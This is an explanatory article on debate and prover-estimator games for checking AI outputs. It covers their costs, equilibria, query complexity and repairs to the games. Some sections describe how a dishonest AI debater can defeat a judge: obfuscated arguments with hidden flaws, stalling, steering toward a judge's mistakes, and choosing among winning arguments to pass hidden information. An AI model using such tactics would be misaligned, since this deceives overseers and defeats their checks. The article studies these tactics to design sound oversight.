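# Debate-style games for certifying AI outputs: what they cost and whether they reward honesty

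## What is a certification game, and what does each side spend?

A certification game is a procedure for deciding whether to accept an AI system's output when checking all of it is impractical. One AI system proposes an answer and defends it, a second looks for mistakes, and a judge with limited time or ability decides the winner by ruling on a small part of their dispute. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known version. Such games belong to the field of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check.

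A game of this kind is useful only if honest players tend to win it, and can do so without too much computation or too much reading by the judge. If an honest player needs a year of computation to win, or the judge still has to read everything, the reviewer is no better off than before.

Reviewers of computer code already face the problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not revert a larger share of its changes, so the thinner review did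 no obvious damage, although reverts miss many defects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review also became rarer in open-source repositories for AI research as traces of AI authorship increased. AI-written changes there got less review than others, but weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

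Research results can be harder to check than code. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that completes a quantitative social science project. The resulting paper depends on many decisions, each with several plausible options, and the agent's instructions leave out some of the rules that matter. For example, they may not forbid computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the paper might see no sign that the agent had done this.

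### A dispute about one code change

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dispute over a large pull request could run. One AI system submits the change. A second reviews it and claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first system traces the function on that input and argues that the value is correct. The reviewer now has a short trace to attack instead of a whole code base. It picks the step that calls a library function and claims that the library does not behave as the trace assumes. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that production runs a different version from the one documented. A person can then look up the production version and say who is right.

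That person has not read the pull request and does not need to understand it. Each reply narrowed the argument and made a larger claim depend on a smaller one. If the documentation applies, the library call behaves as stated, so the step in the trace is correct and the objection to the function fails.

The lookup gives no direct evidence about the rest of the change, so the judge relies on the reviewer having chosen the best objection it could find. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on all the ways the game could continue, which are far too many to show anyone, but a single game between two strong players is still evidence about the move.

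### Roles, payoffs and guarantees

The prover proposes an answer and defends it, and the challenger disputes it. The judge is the limited person or model whose ruling on a small part of the dispute decides the payoffs. Papers also use other names for the two sides, such as Alice and Bob or claimer and skeptic. In the original debate game, both players state their own answers.

Most of these games are zero-sum, so if the ruling gives the prover a payoff of +1, the challenger receives −1. The total is no longer zero once each side's effort is counted, because a long and pointless argument can leave both sides worse off.

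Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover with a correct answer wins. Soundness is the guarantee that a prover with a wrong answer loses to an honest challenger. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give an exact version for questions with a yes-or-no answer, where the prover argues for "yes". They choose two probabilities, c above one half and s below it, and require the following:

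- If the true answer is yes, the honest prover gets the judge to accept with probability at least c, whatever the challenger does.
- If the true answer is no, the honest challenger holds the probability of acceptance down to at most s, whatever the prover does.

When c is 1 and s is 0, the honest side always wins. When the two numbers are closer together, one can run the game several times and take the majority verdict. The definition requires the honest player to win within a fixed limit on computing time but sets no limit for the dishonest player.

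### Oracles, polynomial time and PSPACE

To prove theorems about such games, researchers represent the person as a human-judgment oracle, which answers one small yes-or-no question in a single step without revealing how it reached the answer. Each question to the oracle counts as one unit of work. In the 2023 framework of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the two players use what they learned in training to predict what a person would say. Only the judge's questions go to a human rater, so the human effort a game requires is measured by the number of questions the judge asks.

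The game has a challenger partly because of the oracle. In interactive proofs, an older family of procedures, a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the result of an enormous computation without an opponent. These methods need a mathematically precise description of the task, but nobody can write down the code for human judgment. The main theorems behind them become false when the computation includes calls to a black box, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this problem by having two players compete.

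A polynomial-time judge does work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Doubling the length then multiplies the work by four or eight. If the work grows exponentially, each added symbol may double it, and even fairly short questions soon require more computation than is realistic. Theorists therefore use "polynomial time" to mean roughly "feasible".

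PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples from Irving and colleagues include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process over an exponential number of steps, as long as its state at any moment has a short description. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in the class, but a polynomial-time judge can settle any of them by watching two optimal players with unlimited computing power.

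### Three senses of "the best strategy"

The strength of a claim that honesty is the best strategy depends on the equilibrium concept behind it. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses one small game to show how these concepts differ. The game's payoffs could describe a client who can inspect a delivery or skip the inspection, and a contractor who can do careless or careful work. Each cell gives the client's payoff first and the contractor's second.

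| | Careless work | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the inspection | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Inspect | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Skipping is the client's dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. The client's payoff from skipping is 1 instead of 0 against careless work, and 3 instead of 2 against careful work.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The contractor foresees that the client will skip the inspection and does careless work, so both end up with 1.

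In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side commits first and the other responds as well as it can. If the client commits to inspecting, the contractor's best response is to work carefully, and the client receives a payoff of 2. The commitment must be binding, because otherwise the client would be tempted to skip the inspection. The client can do better by committing to inspect at random slightly more than half the time, which keeps the contractor careful and raises the client's average payoff to nearly 2.5.

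The strongest of these guarantees is that honesty is a dominant strategy, because a player can rely on it without knowing anything about the opponent. Li and colleagues prove this for their protocol. They contrast it with the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where the prover commits first. Every dishonest prover in that protocol can lose to some challenger, but the challenger's winning strategy depends on the prover's strategy, possibly in a complicated way. Li and colleagues also say that training for a dominant-strategy equilibrium is much more stable in practice. That may well be true, but their paper is theoretical and does not test it.

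Conitzer notes that Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide in two-player zero-sum games if the leader can commit to a random mixture of moves. The order of commitment still matters computationally in prover-estimator debate, because the challenger builds its strategy by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which works only if the prover's strategy is fixed.

The order in which players commit can even decide whether a game produces useful information. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses games without a challenger, in which a prover always argues for "yes" and a judge learns how much to believe it. If the judge commits to a way of checking before it sees the question, and the prover then adapts, every equilibrium is complete and sound. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages.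 If both choose at the same time, a sound way of checking is an equilibrium, but so is a judge who ignores the prover. Prover-estimator debate avoids the failure that occurs when the prover commits first, because its designers fix the judging rules before either player commits.

### What the sides spend

The most visible burden is the length of the written argument, which includes everything the prover has to put on record, whether or not anybody reads it. The prover's and challenger's computation should be counted separately, because the same protocol can require little from one side and a prohibitive amount from the other. One example is an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side has enough computation to find. Designers try hardest to reduce the number of human judgments, and some count the individual bits that the judge reads.

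The remaining resource is money. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol for checking mathematical proofs in which the prover deposits a stake with its claim. The challenger pays a bounty to ask for more detail on a step. The prover collects the bounty if it can supply the detail; otherwise, the challenger takes the stake.

A game that uses less of one resource often uses more of another. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which the prover writes down every intermediate value of a computation and the challenger points to one that does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads only 23 bits, 20 to identify the challenged gate and three to check it. But the prover has to write out about a million values, and a count of human judgments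 alone would leave that work out.

### Five tests for necessary work

Necessary work is the computation, detail and judging without which the verdict would be less reliable. A game can reach correct verdicts and still cause a great deal of other work. One that leads both sides to do only what is necessary would pass five tests:

1. Defending a true answer costs little more than finding it.
2. Refuting a lie costs no more than telling it.
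3. The judge inspects little, even when the full argument is long.
4. The prover writes out detail only where the challenger disputes something.
5. Neither side gains by making the other work for nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues aimed to limit two of these in their 2023 paper. The honest prover should not need much more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgments should not grow with the size of the computation. The comparison between lying and refuting goes back to Irving and colleagues, who based their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treated whether that is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

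A protocol can pass some of the tests and fail others. The 2023 protocols need only a constant number of human judgments, but the prover has to write out the full argument in advance. In the pull-request example, the prover would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before anybody had objected to any of it. Carré and colleagues let the prover begin with a sketch and supply detail only on request. But a challenger who can ask for free may swamp the prover with useless questions, much as a code reviewer could demand a trace of every function in the change. The bounty is there to discourage this. They also considered a challenger who asks nothing, and the prospect of winning the stake gives that challenger a reason to look for errors.

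### Training a model and checking a single output

The same rules can be used to train a model or to check a single output, and resources are spent differently in each case. In training, the prover and the challenger play many games, and both learn from rewards based on the judge's rulings. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human rulings, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. They think the debating model can answer without a debate once it is trained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate in everyday use, but without a human judge, and the user would trust the prover's output unless the challenger pointed out a flaw. Both schemes need human judgments only during training. The proof-checking protocol of Carré and colleagues needs no training phase, but it runs separately for each claimed proof, and somebody has to put up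 money each time.

The two uses also call for different guarantees. Li and colleagues explain that soundness on average over many questions is enough for training, because players who maximise their expected win rate will reach an equilibrium in which they are honest on all but a small fraction of questions. This is less reassuring to an engineer deciding whether to merge a specific change, which may belong to that fraction. Their protocol gives a guarantee for each question, but a single run may have only a small chance of exposing a wrong answer. A user who wants near certainty therefore has to repeat the game many times, using more resources with each repetition.

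## Is honesty the best strategy when computation costs nothing?

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems receive the same question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the judge's instructions can be as simple as picking the player who said the most useful true thing.

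"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. The first player answers Alaska and the second answers Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first player had instead changed its answer to Hawaii, it should have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule holds both players to a single line of argument, so the judge never needs a full list of the points for and against each place.

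### Why one path is enough

A small example shows why a single line of argument can settle a question. Suppose the prover argues for "yes" in a debate with three moves. The prover moves first, the challenger replies, and the prover moves last. Each move is a choice between left and right, so there are eight possible debates. The table lists the side the judge would favour at the end of each.

| Prover opens | Challenger replies | Winner if the prover ends with left | Winner if the prover ends with right |
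|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Challenger | Prover |
| Left | Right | Challenger | Challenger |
| Right | Left | Prover | Challenger |
| Right | Right | Challenger | Prover |

The true answer is "yes" if the prover has an opening move that lets it win whatever the challenger replies. Opening with left fails, because the challenger replies with right and wins whatever the prover does next. Opening with right works, because the prover has a winning final move after either reply, so the true answer is "yes" and a prover who plays well wins. If the bottom-right cell read "Challenger" instead, the true answer would be "no", and a good challenger would win by replying with right when the prover opens with right. In both cases, the judge rules on only one of the eight possible debates. With 100 such moves, there would be more than 10^30 possible debates, and the judge would still rule on only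 one.

Longer debates let the same judge settle harder questions. With no moves, a polynomial-time judge can decide only the problems it can solve alone. With one move, the prover can supply a solution for the judge to check, which covers the problems in NP. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE.

The players can narrow a dispute over a long computation to a single step by repeatedly cutting the computation in half. A computer with a polynomial amount of memory has at most exponentially many possible states, so it either stops within exponentially many steps or repeats itself forever. The prover claims that the computation ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains halfway through. The challenger picks the half it disputes, the prover states the contents at the middle of that half, and they continue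 until one step remains, which the judge checks. This takes 20 rounds for a computation of about a million steps and 100 rounds for one of 2^100 steps.

If the claim is true, the prover can state the true midpoint every time, and the challenger never finds a false half. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint the prover invents. The challenger picks a false half each round, until the prover has to defend a single false step in front of the judge.

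Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16, but suppose a dishonest prover claims seven. Asked to split that count, it says four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. The challenger disputes the three, since only 11 and 13 are prime in that range. The prover says that two of the three are from 8 to 11, then that one of those two is 8 or 9, and finally that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 9 equals 3 times 3.

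### What the theorem assumes

The result holds for players with unlimited computation. In the halving game, an honest player may need to know the state of a machine after 2^99 steps, which no real computer could work out by running the machine. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) separates two requirements for a debate protocol. Both players should be honest when each plays its best response, and this should remain true when they have realistic limits on computation. The 2018 theorem supports only the first requirement. When computation is limited, a player may be able to tell a lie that its opponent lacks the computation to refute, even if the lie took little computation to produce.

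The case for honesty also assumes optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal players will still try to be honest and will only miss some arguments, but they call this far from a solid argument. They also describe how training could go in circles. Both players learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, so a player that starts lying again wins. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models do become honest.

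The judge must also rule correctly at the end of the path. In the table above, a judge who was wrong only about the bottom-right cell would be right about seven of the eight debates but could still reach the wrong verdict, because a strong challenger would steer towards that cell. Good players make this problem worse because they are better at finding the judge's mistakes. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. They suggest majority votes among judges, and training or selecting better judges.

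Their experiment with handwritten digits shows the effect of an imperfect judge. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing three pixels each. They searched 10,000 simulated continuations to choose each pixel, so their play was fairly close to optimal. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar got credit for an image if any of the nine false digits succeeded.

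Most of the liar's wins came from a few confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules probably contributed by letting players reveal only pixels that belonged to the written digit, so an honest player could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%.

The halving method is also limited to deterministic computations. If each step involves chance, a dishonest prover can pick the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

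Different true arguments can lead to the same correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a player can choose among winning arguments to give the judge information about an unrelated matter, with little or no loss in its chance of winning.

The halving game passes two of the five tests for necessary work: the judge inspects little, and the prover gives detail only about the half that the challenger disputes. The other three tests concern the players' effort, which the theorem assumes is free. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that defending a true answer takes little more work than finding it, that refuting a lie takes no more work than telling it, or that neither side gains by wasting the other's effort. In the prime-counting game, for example, the prover needed no computation to replace six with seven, but the challenger had to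 know the true count in each range. For numbers of 100 binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 steps, or about a million billion.

### How many bits must the judge read?

The 2018 theorem allows the judge any polynomial amount of work, which could be far more than a person can do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much of this work is unavoidable. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the debate transcript together, in a game where the honest player can always force the correct verdict.

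For a question that a circuit of s two-input logic gates can answer, the number of bits is at most log₂(s) + 3, which gives the 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The first log₂(s) bits identify a gate, and the other three are the value the prover claimed for it and the values of its two inputs. If the prover's final answer is wrong, the challenger can always name a bad gate, because a circuit with no local mistakes would have given the right answer. For example, if the challenger names an AND gate with inputs 1 and 1 for which the prover wrote 0, the prover loses. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit, so a circuit of about a trillion gates needs 43.

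The prover can write much less if the circuit is shallow. In a second protocol from the same paper, the players start at the output and work backwards, taking turns to choose which input of the current gate to follow, until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and then looks up the input bit. If the million gates form 20 levels, the players write 20 bits and the judge reads 21. If they form 100,000 levels, the judge has to read 100,001 bits, and the long transcript with its 23-bit check looks much better. The designer therefore has to choose between a short transcript and a short check only when the circuit is deep.

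The paper's main theorem states that the questions with a debate query complexity of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which includes every problem the original game can settle. Here n is the length of the input, and O(log n) means the number of bits read grows at most in proportion to log n. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the computer a hint of polynomial length that may depend on the input's length but not its content.

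One half of the proof applies the circuit protocol to the judge. An ordinary debate reduces a PSPACE problem to a polynomial-time check, which a polynomial-size circuit can carry out. The prover also writes out this circuit's values, and the challenger points to one error. For the other half, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a judge who reads only O(log n) bits has only polynomially many positions it could ever look at. They therefore shorten the debate to polynomial length and write the judge's whole procedure into a table, which serves as the hint.

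The judge cannot do much better than this. To answer a question that depends on all n bits of its input, a judge must read at least log(n) bits, or at least log(n) − 3 if the judge tosses coins and accepts an error rate of one third. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. That is somewhat oversimplified, because the number also depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If that size is the cube of the input length, their formula gives about 63 bits, which is still a tiny fraction of the input.

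The judge can also settle easier problems, those solvable in polynomial time, with very little memory. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, proves that a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses are enough to make the chance of error as small as desired. The judge secretly chooses one part of the prover's reports to check.

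These figures exclude the players' own effort, which goes beyond producing the prover's long transcript. In the million-gate example, the challenger may have to evaluate the whole circuit to find the one bad gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of players with limited computation as an open problem, along with how to count human value judgments, which are harder than checking one logic gate.

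### When the players can only reveal evidence

Even with unlimited computation, honesty can fail if the rules don't let the honest player present enough evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a game in which the players can only reveal facts, one each per round for N rounds. The judge starts with accurate odds and updates them correctly on the facts, but ignores that the players chose which facts to reveal. The closer a player's answer is to the judge's final belief, compared with its opponent's answer, the better that player does.

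Suppose the question is whether all ten parts of a machine work. Each part independently has an even chance of working, and in this case they all do. With ten rounds, the honest player shows the judge all ten parts and wins. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins whenever it depends on no more facts than there are rounds, because either player can then reveal all of those facts.

With three rounds, the honest player can show only three working parts, and its opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge is still uncertain about seven parts and puts the chance that all ten work at 1 in 128, so the answer "almost certainly not" beats the correct answer, "yes". "Yes" is also harder to prove than "no", because a single broken part would prove "no".

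A dishonest player can also stall by revealing a fact that seems to disprove the true answer. The honest player then has to use a round to reveal a second fact that rebuts the first. In a harsher version, each such objection takes several rounds to answer, and the judge stops the debate before the honest player can finish.

Debate tracks the truth better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence whose weights add up. Both players then present their strongest points, and the judge's error depends on the difference in weight between the evidence each side had no time to present. The error can still be large. If one side has ten points of weight 1 and the other has a single point of weight 3, a two-round debate ends 3 to 2 in favour of the weaker case. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the speaking order changes the players' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking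 the truth.

These failures depend heavily on the ban on larger claims. In the original game, the prover could claim that all ten parts work, and the challenger would have to name a broken one for the judge to inspect. The players could even settle whether the number of working parts is odd in four rounds of halving, whereas in the fact-revealing game the judge stays at 50% until one player has shown all ten. Kovařík and Carey themselves say that high-level claims, and holding players to them, seem critical to the success of debate. Their examples are better evidence against debates in which players only reveal facts than against debate in general.

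A well-chosen rule can help the judge even when the players only present evidence. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who asks two economists for four historical examples each on the effects of minimum wages. One economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has eight, so both can supply four. The politician can announce a random ranking of all possible groups of four in advance and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked group. The first economist can choose from 35,960 groups and the other from only 70, so the economist with less support would win about 0.2% of the time.

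The rule works only if the side with more examples deserves to win. Finding a good rule can also be hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete in general. The better-supported economist may also have to search thousands of groups to find the best one, and that search adds no information about minimum wages.

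## Can a cheap lie force the honest side into impossible work?

A dishonest prover can look for an argument whose false step takes more computation to find than the players have. Both players may know that the conclusion is wrong, and therefore that some step is wrong, without knowing which one. Li and colleagues call these obfuscated arguments the major obstacle theorists faced in designing debate rules with provable guarantees.

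### Physics debates between people

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after a project at OpenAI in which people played the parts of the AI systems. Two debaters who knew some physics argued over short conceptual puzzles, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, before judges who knew little physics. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. When a dishonest trick worked, the team changed the rules and tried again. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

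In free-form debates, the dishonest player often escaped by dodging questions or pretending to misunderstand them. The team therefore made the debaters state separate claims and devoted each new round to one disputed claim. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained that a judge who doesn't know the subject would only be guessing which claim to choose, whereas the debaters know which mistakes are real. The new rules therefore let a debater choose the claim by giving up a small part of its score. An honest player who has spotted a real mistake regains those points by winning, while a liar who attacks one correct claim after another keeps losing points and never recovers them.

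The next difficulty was ambiguous wording. In a puzzle about icebergs, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one part of the argument, and the ice alone in another. Each part sounded right by itself, and if the opponent attacked one, the debater could switch to the meaning that made it true.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. The rules call for saving a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent is attacking, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it answers at random, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge a contradiction. If it answers consistently, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false. Nobody can copy a person, so the human players used substitutes, such as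 returning to the earlier point in the debate and committing to a meaning there.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. But that result again assumes players with unlimited computation.

None of these changes prevented obfuscated arguments. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, and used Bernoulli's principle to argue for the wrong answer. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong because a separate argument about perpetual motion contradicted it, but she couldn't find the faulty step. The team came to think they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying.

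Cross-examination doesn't help in such a case because it works by catching players who change their story, and a player with an obfuscated argument can define every term and repeat the same answers however often the opponent asks. Questioning a copy of that player can't reveal where the flaw is if the copy doesn't know either.

The experiments show that the problem can arise, but not how often it would. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the project, and that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can produce obfuscated arguments at will. The team had written some, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at it with practice. She also said that some arguments in mechanics might strike her as fishy, for instance because they avoided a simpler approach based on energy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea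 what to expect. A judge usually has no idea what to expect either. Barnes concluded that debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

### One flaw in a thousand places

A dishonest prover can hide a flaw with little effort. Suppose it is defending a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that neither player knows to be true or false, and makes two claims: A is true, and if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The challenger knows that F is false but can't tell which claim to attack without working out whether A is true.

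If the challenger attacks the claim that A is true, the prover picks another uncertain statement, B. It then claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The prover can keep splitting claims this way for as long as it likes. After 20 rounds, the full argument has about a million claims at the lowest level, and if A is false, only one of them is false. The prover only has to write the 20 pairs along the path that the challenger picks.

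Guessing rarely finds the flaw in arguments of this shape. Suppose each claim rests on 10 sub-claims and there are three such levels, giving 1,000 claims at the bottom. A challenger who guesses has a one in ten chance of picking the right branch at each level, so it finds a single hidden flaw in one debate out of 1,000, and the liar wins the rest. A 95% chance of catching the flaw at least once would require about 3,000 debates. With six levels, the chance of catching it in each debate falls to one in a million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise describes the opponent of an obfuscated argument as unable to do better than random guessing.

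A random path is much more likely to reach a flaw if a false conclusion requires many of them. If 100 of the 1,000 claims at the bottom were false, a random path would reach a false one in about a tenth of debates. So an argument that would stay sound despite a few errors is much easier to check than one that fails if any step is wrong.

The judge cannot take a challenger's word that an argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a true argument. If a false argument has one flawed part in 1,000, 99.9% of its parts would pass a spot check. The judge would need on the order of 1,000 checks to tell it from a true argument, which is the work the game was meant to avoid. Calling such debates a draw would not help either, because, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* points out, a dishonest player could then force a draw whenever it liked,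 and players learn nothing from training games that keep ending in draws.

### The factoring example

Barnes illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has made the primes public. A computer can quickly show that the number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding those factors.

A short calculation can show that 91 is not prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 cannot be prime. The remainder is easy to find because 2^12 is 4,096, which is one more than 45 times 91. Multiplying by 2 twelve more times therefore doesn't change the remainder, so 2^90 leaves the same remainder as 2^6, which is 64. Practical primality tests are more careful versions of the same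 idea, and they work on numbers with hundreds of digits.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into 1,000 intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The prover wrote them without doing any mathematics and doesn't know which one is false.

The challenger can run a primality test and be certain that the prover is wrong, but to win the debate it must name the interval that contains the factor. Anyone who could reliably answer such questions for any interval could also factor the number, by asking which half of the range contains the smaller factor, then which half of that half, and so on. That factor has about 1,024 binary digits, so finding it would take about 1,024 questions. The prover's lie took 1,000 short sentences, but refuting it requires the challenger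 to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve in practice.

Filan raised an obvious objection in the interview. The challenger could present the primality test itself, with a proof that the test is reliable. The prover could reply that this proof contains a mistake that the prover can't find, just as the challenger says about the intervals. But the proof is fairly short, and a real mistake in it would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. A judge who understood this could tell the two complaints apart, so factoring is better as an illustration than as a realistic attack. The physics debates are more worrying, because a judge who doesn't know physics has no similar way to tell which search should have succeeded.

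Factoring was still hard in early December 2026. In September, Eric Lu at the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from the same series of challenges as RSA-2048. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the factorization took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and used a known method, the general number field sieve. By the usual formula for the sieve's running time, RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work.

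Factoring theory may have advanced too, but not in a way that helps the challenger. In November, Google published a paper in which Cogentic, its system of AI agents, presents a proof of a better upper limit on factoring time than the one Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance published in 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that the result still had to be examined and that Google had not yet released the files for checking the proof by computer. Mathematicians already expected the number field sieve's running time to grow this way but had no proof. Going by the main terms in the two formulas, the new limit would beat the old one only for numbers with trillions of digits. Later that month, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA encryption. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity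 panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the paper Anthropic then released dealt with other encryption schemes.

The factoring example would no longer work if someone found a fast factoring method, but a liar could still use any other question that is easy to ask and hard to answer.

### Writing out the whole computation

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered the first repair, which they call doubly-efficient debate because both the honest player and the judge must be able to do their work efficiently. The prover can no longer rest its case on large claims that nobody has worked through. Both players and the judge know a procedure for answering the question, which may be a computer program or a set of written instructions, and some of its steps may ask for human judgment. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the game runs as follows:

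1. The prover carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. The challenger names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier results on which that step depends.
3. The judge redoes that step, putting at most one question to a person. The prover wins if the step is correct and loses otherwise.

If the prover's final answer is false, an honest challenger can always find a wrong step by carrying out the procedure itself and comparing the two records. As in the circuit game, a false final answer guarantees that the records differ somewhere. All the results before the first difference agree, so the prover must have made an error at the step where the records first differ.

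For a procedure with T steps, each honest player does work of order T log T. The log T factor comes from the work of keeping track of positions in the record, and is about 20 for a million steps. The judge needs at most one human judgment, however many steps the procedure has. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest player has unlimited computation, because there is only one correct record and any lie must depart from it somewhere.

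In the factoring example, the procedure could be a primality test. A prover who claimed that RSA-2048 was prime would have to write out the whole test, and the challenger would find the false step by running the test itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the prover bring its own solution and justification, if the procedure for checking them is short enough to run. The bare claim that an interval contains no factor would fail this check because it comes with no justification. The prover could justify it by trying every number in the interval, but the record of those trials would be far too long to write.

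The game avoids obfuscated arguments by restricting which arguments a prover may use. It covers questions whose full justification the honest player can feasibly write out or check. It doesn't show how to find a flaw in an argument too large for that player to write out or check.

### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a human judgment as the answer of a person picked at random, so each question has some probability of getting a "yes". Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps university students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and experts may disagree about whether a particular study has one.

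The prover claims that the procedure, run with real human answers, would end in "yes" at least two thirds of the time. At each step it states a probability for the next answer. It might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The players then draw a random number together to decide which answer goes into the record. Each gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a fresh copy of the other, and they add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43, which leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the prover records a "yes".

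The joint draw stops either player from choosing convenient outcomes. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other. Fresh copies help keep the numbers independent because they can't adjust their number to one they haven't seen. The 2018 halving game had no such safeguard.

The challenger may abort at any step to dispute the stated probability. The judge then asks many people that one question. If the share who say "yes" is close enough to the prover's figure, the prover wins; otherwise the challenger does. A challenger that aborts over an accurate figure will therefore almost certainly lose. If the challenger never aborts, the last entry in the record decides the game, and the judge doesn't need to ask anyone.

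Small errors in the probabilities could still add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore includes a Lipschitz condition, which uses a number K to limit how much these errors can change the final result. When K is 1, an error of at most one percentage point in the probability of every human answer changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most one point.

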